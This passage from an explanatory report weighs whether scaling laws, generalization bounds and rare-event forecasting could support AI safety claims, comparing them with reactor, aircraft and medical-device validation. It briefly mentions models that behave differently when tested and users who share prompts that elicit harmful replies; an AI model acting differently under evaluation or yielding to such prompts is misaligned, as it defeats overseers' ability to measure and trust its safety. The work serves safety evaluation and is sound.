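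### From loss to performance on tasks

Developers and regulators usually want to know whether a model can answer medical questions or write working programs, rather than its average loss. Under V&V 40, manufacturers assess whether they have validated the same quantity they will rely on. An accurate forecast of the loss does not meet that test when the claim is about how well the model performs a task.

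A model's accuracy on individual tokens can differ greatly from its success rate on a whole task. If a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, and the model gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability q¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

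The steady improvement in the first column looks like a sudden jump in the second. A developer who had only tested models that scored up to 50% in the first column would see almost no sign that the task was becoming possible. Tasks also depend on particular facts and skills, which may account for few of the tokens in the average.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results for 46 tasks to find out how often performance follows a predictable trend. A task counted as predictable if its score, plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, was close to a straight line. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) were predictable. In the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was very noisy, or showed no trend.

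The same task could also show a different trend in another team's experiments. Lourie and colleagues compared two projects that shared ten tasks and showed three whose trends differed. On a test of common-sense questions, performance rose and fell in one project but followed a clean trend in the other. The projects used different architectures, task formats and numbers of answer choices.

The text used to measure the loss also mattered. One training data set appeared better for a question-answering task when the team measured the loss on ordinary web pages, and the other appeared better when they measured it on computer code. A developer could therefore pick the wrong data for a large model even with an accurate scaling law for the loss.

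The 39% comes from one list of tasks, so it is not a general rate of success. Some of the irregularity may also come from how the experiments were done. For example, a reading test called BoolQ showed no trend in one project because the project's models covered too narrow a range of losses, but it showed a trend in another project with a wider range. Lourie and colleagues say their result applies to current practice and expect that better methods may overcome some of the difficulties.

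Researchers could respond by changing how they score the tasks. In the ten-token example, the jump would disappear if they measured the probability of each correct token instead of counting completed tasks. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews this work, finds that a careful choice of score reduces the irregularity but does not eliminate it. A smoother score may also be a worse measure of what the user needs, for example when one wrong token stops a program from running.

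The same review makes a stronger case for the loss as a guide. It cites a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models trained on the same data have equal capability when their losses are equal, even if they differ in size, architecture or how they split text into tokens. This would explain some of the reversals that Lourie and colleagues saw between data sets. But a developer can't use this finding alone to predict the score at a loss that no model has yet reached. The curve relating loss to score can bend beyond the last measured point, and Lourie and colleagues found irregular trends even with the training data held fixed.

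*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that averaging the loss across tokens hides useful signals, because the loss may be falling on some tokens and rising on others. It also argues that no simple formula fits every task, and it trains a neural network to forecast task scores from the losses on individual tokens. Marin uses a simpler method, a two-step regression, to forecast scores in general knowledge, programming and school mathematics. Either method could be tested one task at a time by registering a forecast of the score before training the larger model.

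## Measures meant to predict generalization

Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as networks grow, but they don't explain why a network that could memorise its training data also does well on data it has never seen. Theories of generalization usually start from the generalization gap:

gap = L − L̂

Here L is the network's error rate on all the data it might be given, and L̂ is its error rate on the n training examples. Image networks often reach zero training error, in which case the gap between the two equals L. For example, a network that labels every training image correctly but mislabels 8% of new images has a gap of 8 percentage points.

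A developer with spare data can measure L directly. Theorists want to predict L from the training data and the trained network alone, because doing so would show what makes a network generalize. They have offered generalization bounds and generalization measures. A bound is a guaranteed upper limit on L. A measure is a number that should be higher for networks with a larger gap, so it can rank networks by gap without giving the gap's size. Many measures are simplified versions of bounds.

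### How a bound works

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") compare the trained network with a guess made before training. The analyst first chooses a probability distribution P over possible weights without looking at the training data. After training, the analyst chooses a second distribution Q, usually the trained weights plus some random noise. In one standard version, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

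L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √{ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / 2n }

L(Q) is the average error rate on new data of networks drawn from Q, and L̂(Q) is their average error rate on the training data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), measures how far Q is from P. It is small if the trained weights were already fairly likely under P, and large if training had to pick out very particular weights.

With 50,000 training images in ten classes, no training error and δ = 0.05, the bound guarantees an error of at most 22% if the divergence is 5,000 nats. If the divergence is 100,000 nats, the bound is 100%. Random guessing gets 90% of such images wrong, so the second bound is vacuous, meaning it guarantees nothing better than guessing. The bound becomes vacuous at a divergence of about 81,000 nats, which is less than 0.01 nats per weight for a network with 10 million weights.

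The guarantee accounts for chance in how the training data were sampled, much as the 59-run rule accounts for chance in how a set of reactor simulations was sampled. It applies to noisy copies of the network, not to the exact network the developer trained.

### Bounds for language models

For a single model h, ln(1/P(h)) can replace the divergence. If P favours models that compress into a small file, this term is roughly the file's size in bits times ln 2. The idea is that a model that fits in a small file can't have memorised much of a large data set.

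In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models. They treated each document as one data point. Because a training set has far fewer documents than tokens, they had to compress the models so heavily that the models generated ungrammatical text.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead. Tokens in a document depend on one another, so the researchers used a theorem about sequences that doesn't require independence. With m training tokens, the bound is

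expected loss ≤ training loss + Δ √{ [ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / 2m }

Δ is the range of possible losses on a token. The loss has no upper limit if a model can give the correct token a probability near zero, so the researchers cap it by mixing a little random guessing into the model's predictions. Their bounds are non-vacuous for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, when its weights are rounded to between two and four bits each.

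A rough calculation shows how loose such a bound is. At two bits per weight, the model takes up 1.4 × 10¹¹ bits. The training set has 1.2 × 10¹² tokens, so the square root in the bound is about 0.20. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 10% random guessing, Δ is about 18 bits, so the bound exceeds the training loss by about 3.6 bits per token. Random guessing would give a loss of 15 bits, so the bound is far from vacuous. But the scaling law predicts a total loss of only 2.8 bits for Chinchilla, and a tenfold increase in compute lowers it by 0.1 bits. Lotfi and colleagues tune the share of guessing, which can tighten the bound, but a bound of this size is still much too loose to compare two good models.

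The bound also doesn't cover new contexts. The quantity on the left is the loss the model would have if someone kept the contexts from the training text and drew the next token afresh. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the bound is still informative because many continuations are usually possible, for instance at the start of a sentence. They estimate this loss for the GPT-2 models and find a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks. However, GPT-2 came in only four sizes, so a high correlation is easy to get. Versions of LLaMA fine-tuned for conversation had looser bounds, although users may well find those versions more helpful.

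*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened these bounds by accounting for how much the loss varies between tokens. Its bound depends on the number of parameters per token, the variation in loss, and the error from rounding the weights. If developers keep the ratio of parameters to tokens constant, as the Chinchilla rule recommends, the other two quantities fall as models grow, so the bound should get tighter.

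### Ranking thousands of networks

In 2019, almost all generalization bounds were vacuous for the networks people were using. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) therefore tested whether 40 measures could at least rank networks correctly by how well they generalized.

They varied seven settings: batch size, learning rate, depth, width, the optimizer, dropout (switching off random neurons during training) and weight decay (shrinking the weights at each step). Three values for each setting gave 3⁷ = 2,187 small image networks, which they trained on CIFAR-10. Repeats and a second data set of house numbers brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. They stopped training each network when its loss reached 0.01. Otherwise, some networks would have fitted the training data more closely than others, and the training loss alone would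 have predicted much of the ranking.

The score was Kendall's τ, the share of all network pairs that the measure puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A score of 1 means every pair is in the right order, 0 is no better than chance, and −1 means every pair is in the wrong order.

A measure can get a good τ without capturing why networks generalize. Depth had a strong effect on the gap, so a measure that ranked networks by depth alone, and ordered those of equal depth at random, would score 0.362. The researchers therefore also calculated τ among networks that differed in just one setting, then averaged the results over all seven settings. The depth-only measure scores only 0.11 on this average.

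| Measure | τ over all pairs | Average over single settings |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, relative to the size of the weights | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Variation in the gradient at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| A standard PAC-Bayes measure | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.263 | −0.341 |
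| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| True gap plus random noise of 2 percentage points | 0.714 | 0.487 |

Sharpness here reflects how small a change to the weights can raise the training error to 10%. It is related to the curvature that Cohen and colleagues tracked during training. Sharpness was the best measure in the table. It beat the last row, a benchmark that ranks networks by their true gap with some noise added, on the second score, but did much worse than it over all pairs. Its τ of 0.484 means it ordered about 74% of pairs correctly.

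The spectral bound, which multiplies the maximum amounts by which each layer can stretch its input, ordered only about 23% of pairs correctly, so networks with a higher value tended to have a smaller generalization gap. The theorem behind the bound is still valid, because a loose upper limit can rise while the true value falls. But the result shows that proving a bound is no evidence that the quantity in it controls generalization in practice.

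Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small convolutional networks (a type designed for images) on two data sets. They also left out data augmentation, the common practice of adding altered copies of the training images.

### The worst setting instead of the average

In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) objected to averaging a measure's error across settings. A measure that is right in nine settings and always wrong in the tenth has an average error of 10%, which hides the complete failure in the tenth. Averaging the reactor code TRAC's errors over its bypass tests would similarly have hidden that the error changed direction at full scale.

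They tested 24 of the measures on CIFAR-10 and the house numbers. Each test compared two configurations that differed in one respect, such as having two layers or three. They trained each configuration ten times from different random starts and counted how often the measure wrongly predicted which network had the larger gap. They discarded comparisons in which the gaps were too close to distinguish from noise. Of 4,000 comparisons between widths, only 328 remained, because changing the width hardly affected the gap.

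Each of the 24 measures was wrong every time in at least one comparison, so none did better than chance when judged by its worst case.

The researchers then looked for narrower conditions under which a measure was reliable. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of adding training data. But in small, shallow networks, some measures that depend on the size of the weights rose with more data even though the generalization gap shrank. The effect of changing depth was much harder to predict. One PAC-Bayes measure did well when depth increased from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five. Almost all of its failures with depth were on CIFAR-10. An engineer would use such results to set the boundary of a validation domain.

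A measure's worst-case error can't fall as researchers add comparisons, and a maximum error of 100% doesn't show whether failures are rare or common. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore also report the error that each measure stays below in 90% of comparisons, and some measures do well by that standard. They accept that any useful theory will have limits, but they object to summaries that conceal where those limits are.

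### Why no bound can be tight everywhere

Better mathematics can't be the whole answer. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) consider bounds that depend only on the training set, the trained network and the type of network. They prove that no such bound can be close to the true error for every training method and every source of data.

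Suppose a network is trained on 500 of 1,000 images, and networks of its type can fit any labelling of all 1,000. The trained network labels its 500 training images correctly. If its guesses about the other 500 match the true labels, its error over all 1,000 images is zero. If the true labels are unrelated to its guesses, it gets about half of those 500 wrong, for an overall error of about 25%. A formula that depends only on the training set and the trained network must predict the same error in both cases, since neither input changes. Predicting 12.5% keeps the larger of the two mistakes as small as possible, but it is still off by about 12.5 percentage points in each case.

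The theorem applies when the training set is at most half as large as the largest set of examples that the networks could label in every possible way. Any such estimate is then off by at least about 1/8 for roughly half of the combinations of training method and data.

Gastpar and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, if a training method learns some kinds of data well, no estimate of its error can be accurate on all kinds, even if the estimate uses a full description of the method.

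These results do not rule out a tight bound for one training method on one kind of data. They also don't apply to held-out data, which always give a good estimate of the error. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that others dispute how far the results apply to particular published bounds. They recommend that theorists state which data or training methods a bound is for, as engineers already do with their models.

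### Measures that change when the error does not

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested whether the measures stayed stable under small changes to training that barely affected a network's test error. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on pictures of clothing. The path norm, which combines the weights along every route from input to output, had done fairly well in 2019. With plain gradient descent and momentum, it started at around 100,000 and fell as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and neither rose nor fell consistently. Lowering Adam's learning rate tenfold brought it back above 100,000.

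Part of the reason is that many networks compute the same function when their weights are rescaled. In networks with normalization layers, multiplying the weights before such a layer by ten doesn't change any prediction. Zhang and Louis prove that a particular schedule of rising learning rates makes the weights of such networks grow enormously while every prediction stays the same. Any measure that depends on the raw size of the weights then grows too.

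A standard PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to the training method. But it gave nearly the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-10 is much harder. A measure needs to be stable, but stability is not enough to make it predictive. The number of parameters was among the most stable quantities tested, yet Jiang and colleagues had found that it ranks networks in reverse order of how well they generalize.

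Zhang and Louis also examined compression bounds for image networks, which work like those for language models. The bounds were tight, but the compression term hardly changed with the amount or difficulty of the data. Most of each bound was the compressed network's training error, which was large and rose towards its test error as the training set grew. The bound therefore mainly reflected how much accuracy the network lost when compressed.

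Some researchers would defend the sensitive measures, because the choice of optimizer can affect which solution training finds. Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should change when the predictions change, and object only when the measure changes while the predictions stay the same. Only one bound in their tests tracked the difficulty of the data. It depends on how likely a network with random weights is to fit the training data, and they calculate it by treating the network as infinitely wide. It doesn't reflect any effect of the optimizer or of the features a real network learns.

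### Kernel regression, where the formulas work

Theorists can predict the test error itself by making a similar simplification. Kernel regression predicts the value for a new input from the training examples, giving more weight to those more similar to the input, as measured by a fixed formula called the kernel. Simon and colleagues count it among the settings that mathematicians can solve, like the harmonic oscillator in physics.

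Mathematically, a kernel splits any function into a set of patterns and learns some of them more easily than others. Let λᵢ be the ease of learning pattern i, vᵢ the amount of that pattern in the true function, and σ² the noise in the labels. With n training examples and an exact fit to them, the theory first finds the number κ for which

n = Σ rᵢ, where rᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ)

Here rᵢ is the fraction of pattern i that the method learns. The average squared error on new data is then approximately

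error = [ Σ (1 − rᵢ)² vᵢ² + σ² ] × n / (n − Σ rᵢ²)

The sum in the square bracket is the part of the function the method failed to learn. The factor after it is how much fitting noise increases the error. If there are 100 equally easy patterns and 50 examples, each rᵢ is 0.5 and the last factor is 2, so the error is half the total of the vᵢ², plus twice the noise. Unlike a bound, this is a definite prediction that could turn out too high or too low.

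Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan derived a formula of this kind in 2020 and checked it on handwritten digits. In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) tested a related formula that needs only the training data and that statisticians have used since the 1970s. It accurately predicted the test error of kernels taken from large image networks, including ResNet-50, on real photographs. In *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) used simple statistics of the images and their labels to predict how the error falls with more data, without building the kernel first.

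The formula works only when the kernel is fixed, the loss is squared error, and the training examples are independent draws from the same source as the test data. It predicts an average over training sets, so any one run will differ from it somewhat. A neural network behaves like kernel regression only in the neural tangent kernel limit, so researchers have not validated the formula for networks that learn new features.

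### When the data change

All these bounds, measures and formulas assume that the network will meet the same kind of data in use as in training. Without that assumption, the error in use has three parts:

L_use = L̂ + (L − L̂) + (L_use − L)

The theories address only the second part, the generalization gap. The third part is the effect of distribution shift, meaning a change in the data, and ordinary test data don't reveal it either.

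The third part can be the largest. Suppose a medical image network gets 2% of images wrong from one type of scanner and 30% from another, which supplied 5% of the data. The test error is 3.4%. If a hospital uses the two scanners equally, the error there is 16%, although the network and its generalization gap are unchanged. A developer who knew about both scanners could report their errors separately, but would have no error to report for a third scanner that supplied no data.

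One response is to design for the worst case. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) defines the goal as minimizing a network's error on the hardest data source it might be given. This requires listing the possible sources, much as aircraft rules require a manufacturer to consider every critical load. One very noisy source can also dominate the result, even if no network could do well on it.

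### Equal scores, different behaviour

Networks with the same test error can also respond differently to the same change in the data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues at Google (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that score equally well on held-out data but differ in other ways that matter.

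A simple model of an epidemic has the same problem of non-uniqueness as groundwater models. Epidemics with the same early growth can peak with about 30% or about 5% of the population sick, depending on how long people stay infectious.

The researchers then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on some altered images, such as pixelated ones. Networks for detecting eye disease likewise differed more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. The researchers also found underspecification in language processing and in predictions from patient records.

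In a 2019 paper, McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. On sentence pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", their scores ranged from 0% to 66%.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller and colleagues, 2021) compared many image networks and found that those with higher accuracy on ordinary test data usually also had higher accuracy on shifted data, and the relationship was often nearly linear. This is compatible with underspecification, because the paper compared networks of widely differing accuracy, whereas D'Amour and colleagues compared networks that scored the same. The relationship also broke down for some shifts, including certain kinds of image noise and tissue images from a different hospital.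 Teney and colleagues later found real data sets on which the relationship was reversed, so a developer who picked the network with the best ordinary test score could end up with one that did worse in use than a lower-scoring one.

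## What the cases share and what a theory behind an AI safety claim would need

Networks with the same test score can behave differently in use, so a developer needs more than the score to claim that a model is safe. Engineers who rely on predictions also need more than a good match with past tests. The table compares the six engineering cases with the three kinds of learning theory, using one main example for each case that involved several models.

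| Case | Predicted quantity | Where tested | Extrapolation | Stated uncertainty | Margin | Independent review | Direct tests that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor accident (CSAU example) | Peak cladding temperature | Single processes, some at full scale, and small-scale accidents | From small facilities to a full plant | 95th percentile plus itemised corrections | 628 °F | NRC | Separate-effects and integral tests |
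| Yucca Mountain | Radiation dose over a million years | Parts of the model only | 200,000 times the length of the corrosion tests | Mean over 300 sets of inputs | Factor of 50 to 60 | NRC staff, but no completed hearing | Corrosion and heating tests |
| Columbia | Depth of damage to a tile | Projectiles up to 3 cubic inches | 400 times the volume | No quantified range | None: predicted hole deeper than the tile | None | None before re-entry |
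| Aircraft seats | Loads on the floor and the dummy | Baseline seat on a sled | To similar seats in one family | Difference from the baseline test, usually within 10% for peak floor loads | 70 pounds for lumbar load | FAA | Baseline seat |
| Implanted blood pump (worked example) | Haemolysis relative to an approved pump | Three operating conditions | To two more extreme conditions | Uncertainty in test and model | Unclear at one untested condition | FDA, in a real application | Three conditions |
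| Diabetes simulator | Blood glucose under an insulin algorithm | Records of children and adults | From single meals to several days | Spread across 300 virtual patients | No fixed margin | FDA | Supervised human trials |
| Training dynamics | Path of the weights, or best learning rate | Mostly small networks | To much wider networks (µP) | No general error estimate | No limit to compare with | Other researchers | Training the network |
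| Scaling laws | Loss | Small training runs | Up to 10,000 times the compute | Often none | No limit to compare with | Other researchers | Training the large model |
| Generalization theories | Error on new data, or a ranking | Small image networks, some language models | To other networks and data | Confidence level for bounds, none for most measures | No limit to compare with | Other researchers | Held-out test data |

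### What the accepted predictions had in common

Regulators relied on predictions for reactors, aircraft seats and insulin algorithms. In each case, instruments could measure the predicted quantity, and the limit on that quantity did not come from the model. For reactors, the limit on fuel cladding temperature is 2,200 °F, whatever the simulation predicts.

In each case, the applicants compared the model with measurements they had not used to tune it. They also had a reason to trust it beyond those measurements. Reactor analysts matched dimensionless groups, seat manufacturers kept the main load-bearing parts equivalent, and the developers of the diabetes simulator built in known physiology. Each case included some allowance for error. Predictions for the reactor and the seat had to stay below the limit by a margin, and doctors supervised the first patients who tried the insulin algorithms.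 An agency that could refuse the application reviewed the evidence, and physical testing continued in some form.

The Columbia team had a measurable quantity and some calibration tests, but little else on this list. Yucca Mountain is a partial exception, because the NRC staff accepted a dose prediction that nobody could compare with a measured dose. They relied instead on partial tests, a large margin and multiple barriers.

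These conditions come from six selected cases, only one of which ended in disaster, so we can't tell from them how often a prediction that meets the conditions turns out wrong. The cases share some of the conditions only because the agencies' rules require them.

| Condition | Training dynamics | Scaling laws | Generalization theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable quantity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limit set independently of the model | No | No | No |
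| Error measured on independent data | Partly, on small networks | Yes for loss, less often for tasks | Yes, with many failures |
| Reason to extend beyond the tests | For width, in µP | Mainly the past trend | Proofs, for data from the same source |
| Allowance for error | No | Rarely | In bounds only |
| Outside body that can refuse | No | No | No |
| Direct tests continue | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A regulator could supply a limit and an outside reviewer. Only better theory can supply a reason to extend a prediction beyond the tests.

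### What makes neural networks easier or harder to predict

In some respects a neural network is a better subject for theory than a reactor or a mountain. Developers know the equation that updates the weights, and researchers can record every weight. They can also repeat experiments easily, by retraining a small network or sending a trained model the same request thousands of times. Simon and colleagues therefore see complexity, rather than lack of access, as the main obstacle to a theory.

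However, that access belongs mainly to the developer. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see the evidence from real conversations that is most informative about a model's behaviour, because the conversations are private.

Safety quantities are also harder to define than a temperature. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to know how often a model would give useful instructions for making dangerous substances. In one set of experiments, they counted a reply as useful if it contained a particular keyword. This method could count a refusal that mentioned the keyword and miss a dangerous answer that didn't.

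Researchers also don't know which variables make two language models similar enough for a test of one to apply to the other. Engineers use dimensionless groups to judge this for physical systems. Simon and colleagues report that networks with different architectures or training data often develop similar internal representations. This finding might eventually lead to an equivalent for language models, but the apparent similarity depends on how it is measured, and no one has established how widely it holds.

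Users can also search for inputs that cause failures, whereas a burst pipe doesn't adapt to the analysts' test programme. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to one ordinary request in a million. If someone shares a prompt that elicits a harmful reply 10% of the time, and 0.1% of all requests come to use it, the rate rises to about 100 in a million, although the model hasn't changed.

Some models behave differently when they are being tested, so the test can change what it is supposed to measure. OpenAI gives this as a reason for using real conversations, which are less prone to this problem than artificial tests.

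Finally, models change quickly. OpenAI's data from August 2025 to March 2026 covered versions from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4, according to The Daily Pac's blog post *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). An aircraft manufacturer can justify using old tests for a new version of an aircraft by showing that the materials and stresses are nearly the same. AI developers have no accepted way to show that a new model is close enough to the old one for the old tests to apply.

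### Choosing a learning rate with µP

The FDA's approach to medical models can be used to assess a learning theory. In the earlier example, µP scaled a learning rate of 0.004 for a network 256 neurons wide down to 0.00025 for one 4,096 wide. The question of interest is which rate the developer should use for the hidden layers of the wide network. The context of use is this one setting, with the architecture, data, depth and batch size unchanged.

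The theory's influence is high and the consequence of an error is low, so the model risk is 3 on the five-point scale for blood pumps.

Moderate evidence should be enough. To check the program, the developer can train briefly at several widths and confirm that a training step changes the signals by about the same amount at each. To check the theory, the developer can find the best learning rate at widths of 256, 512 and 1,024, then adjust each rate for width. If the adjusted rates drift steadily, the smallest network is too narrow to predict the best rate for wider ones.

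The developer should set the acceptance limit in terms of loss. In the Chinchilla example, ten times the compute lowered the loss by 0.067 nats, so an extra loss of 0.01 nats is equivalent to giving up about 30% of the compute. If the developer sets 0.01 nats as the limit, it can check at a width of 1,024 whether the transferred learning rate gives a loss within 0.01 nats of the loss at the best learning rate.

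The developer still has to extrapolate to a model four times as wide, and µP gives a reason to expect this to work, based on how signals add up across neurons. The developer can also watch the loss and restart if training goes badly. If the checks succeed, µP is credible enough for this use.

### Claiming fewer than one harmful reply in a million

Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot gives usable instructions for a chemical weapon in response to fewer than one request in a million, and relies mainly on a theory to support the claim. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model risk is 5. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) likewise argues that people need more confidence in any software system as its failures become more serious and humans become less likely to catch them.

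The limit may be too lenient. Jones and colleagues note that deployed language models handle billions of requests a day. At one harmful reply in a million, a billion requests would produce 1,000 harmful replies.

The developer first has to say what makes instructions usable, which population of requests the rate refers to, and which version of the model and its safeguards the claim covers. After that, testing can support the claim without any theory. The formula behind the 59-run rule for reactor codes gives the number of requests. If the true rate is one in a million, the chance of n harmless replies in a row should be at most 5%:

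0.999999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999999 ≈ 2,995,731

The developer therefore needs about three million independent requests without one harmful reply. If it plans to tolerate one harmful reply, it needs about 4.7 million. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) applies a close approximation of the formula to fatal accidents in self-driving cars.

A company that handles billions of requests can run a test of three million short replies. If each trial were instead a task in which the model operated software for an hour, the test would take more than 340 years of running time, spread over many copies of the model. The test is also hard to pass. A model with half the permitted rate of harmful replies would produce at least one during the test 78% of the time, and a model with a tenth of the permitted rate would do so 26% of the time.

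Someone also has to judge three million replies. If an automatic judge misses one harmful reply in ten, the developer needs 3.3 million trials to compensate.

The requests must be independent too. A tester might write 30,000 questions and put each in 100 different wordings. If the wording makes no difference to the reply, the 3 million requests count as only 30,000 trials and support a failure rate below one in 10,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers a worse possibility, that the method of generating test cases never produces the inputs that cause failures. An unsafe system could then pass a long run of tests just as a safe one would, so the assessor needs other evidence to rule this out.

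### What a theory must establish to justify fewer trials

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, calculate how much evidence from outside a test can reduce the testing needed. Before testing, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious target ε. The method then makes the most pessimistic assumption consistent with that statement: either the rate is exactly ε, or it is only just above the limit p. To reach 95% confidence that the rate is within the limit, the assessor needs

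n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

trials without a failure. The number 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%.

For self-driving cars, p was human drivers' rate of fatal accidents per mile, and ε was 100 times lower. A standard calculation that uses no prior evidence requires 275 million miles without a fatality. The method requires 69 million with 90% prior confidence that the cars meet the target, and 476 million with 10%.

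The table applies the formula to the chatbot, with p at one in a million and ε at one in 100 million.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most one in 100 million | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million |
| 50% | 3.0 million |
| 90% | 750,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

The theory has to deserve confidence and also show that the rate is well below the limit. If it could show only that the rate is at most half the limit, testing would still take 1.5 million trials, even with 90% confidence in the theory.

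At 95% prior confidence the formula requires no testing, so the whole claim depends on how the developer justifies that figure. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that simple backup systems, such as one that brings the vehicle to a safe stop, could provide part of the justification, because engineers can verify them by conventional methods. A theory of learning would need its own track record. Theorists could build one by predicting how often earlier models would show a defined behaviour before anyone measured it, and by including behaviours common enough to count accurately. They would then have to explain why errors at a rate of one in 1,000 are a guide to errors at one in a million.

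The theory would also have to identify which features of a request can change the rate. Testers could then concentrate on the worst combinations of those features, as aircraft manufacturers concentrate on the critical loads. Without that knowledge, a low predicted rate for ordinary requests would give little assurance about requests written by an attacker.

None of the theories examined here predicts the rate of a harmful behaviour. Scaling laws and generalization bounds concern averages, and a reply that occurs once in a million requests has almost no effect on an average. In the FDA's terms, researchers have not validated the quantity the developer would rely on.

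### Forecasting rare replies from smaller samples

Statisticians can reduce the number of trials without a theory of training. A request that has produced only harmless replies so far may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one, which Jones and colleagues call the request's elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many replies or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a specific harmful text. They then use the ten riskiest requests in a small test to forecast how risky the worst request will be in a larger set.

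The method assumes that, for the riskiest requests, −ln p falls as a power of the number of requests, where p is the elicitation probability. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 typically has a p of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests, p will be about 0.2% for the riskiest request in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

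The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested this on requests for instructions involving 19 chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote the requests. Their forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. Other results depended on what they were forecasting.

| Forecast | Average error as a factor | Simpler statistical method |
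|---|---|---|
| Risk of the worst request | 50 | 250 |
| Share of requests above a chosen risk level | 6–7 | 2,000–11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply, from 1,000 test requests | 20 | 300 |

These factors come from average errors in the logarithm, and a few very large misses can dominate those averages. For the worst request, 72% of all forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

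Even the better method would leave a wide interval in an uncertainty budget. If its forecast can be ten times too low, the developer needs a forecast below one in ten million to support a limit of one in a million. The study extrapolated by about a thousandfold at most. Jones and colleagues assume that the test requests come from the same source as later ones, and they did not study attackers who adapt to the model. They suggest adding uncertainty estimates to future forecasts.

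*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes another way to test with fewer samples. Researchers alter a model's internal activity to create a less safe version, collect its replies, and correct for the change. If a harmful reply is 1,000 times as likely in the altered model, it counts as one-thousandth of a reply in the estimate. The method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and it generally needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing. But each estimate covers only one request, so testers still need a representative set of requests.

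Researchers can also estimate the probability of a rare event through a series of more common ones. If one prompt in ten produces a very long answer, and one in ten of those produces an even longer one, then one prompt in 100 produces the longer kind. Six such steps reach one in a million. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often models produce excessively long or repetitive answers, in some cases with only 200 evaluations. But their prompts come from a procedure that converts random numbers into strings of tokens, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The estimates also changed substantially when they used a different procedure.

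Developers can get closer to real use by replaying past conversations with a new model in place of the old one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes OpenAI's version of this method. The developer counts undesirable replies, records the expected rates as blind predictions before release, and later compares them with the rates users encounter. The paper reports that for GPT-5.4, among categories whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time.

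The Daily Pac reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 and largest errors of roughly a factor of ten, based on about 1.3 million conversations. That accuracy is good for fairly common behaviours, but a sample of that size would contain only about one example of a behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations, which is far too few to estimate its rate. Replays are hardest when a model uses tools, because testers have to reconstruct files and websites that have since changed.

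### Crash tests, statistical certificates and theory

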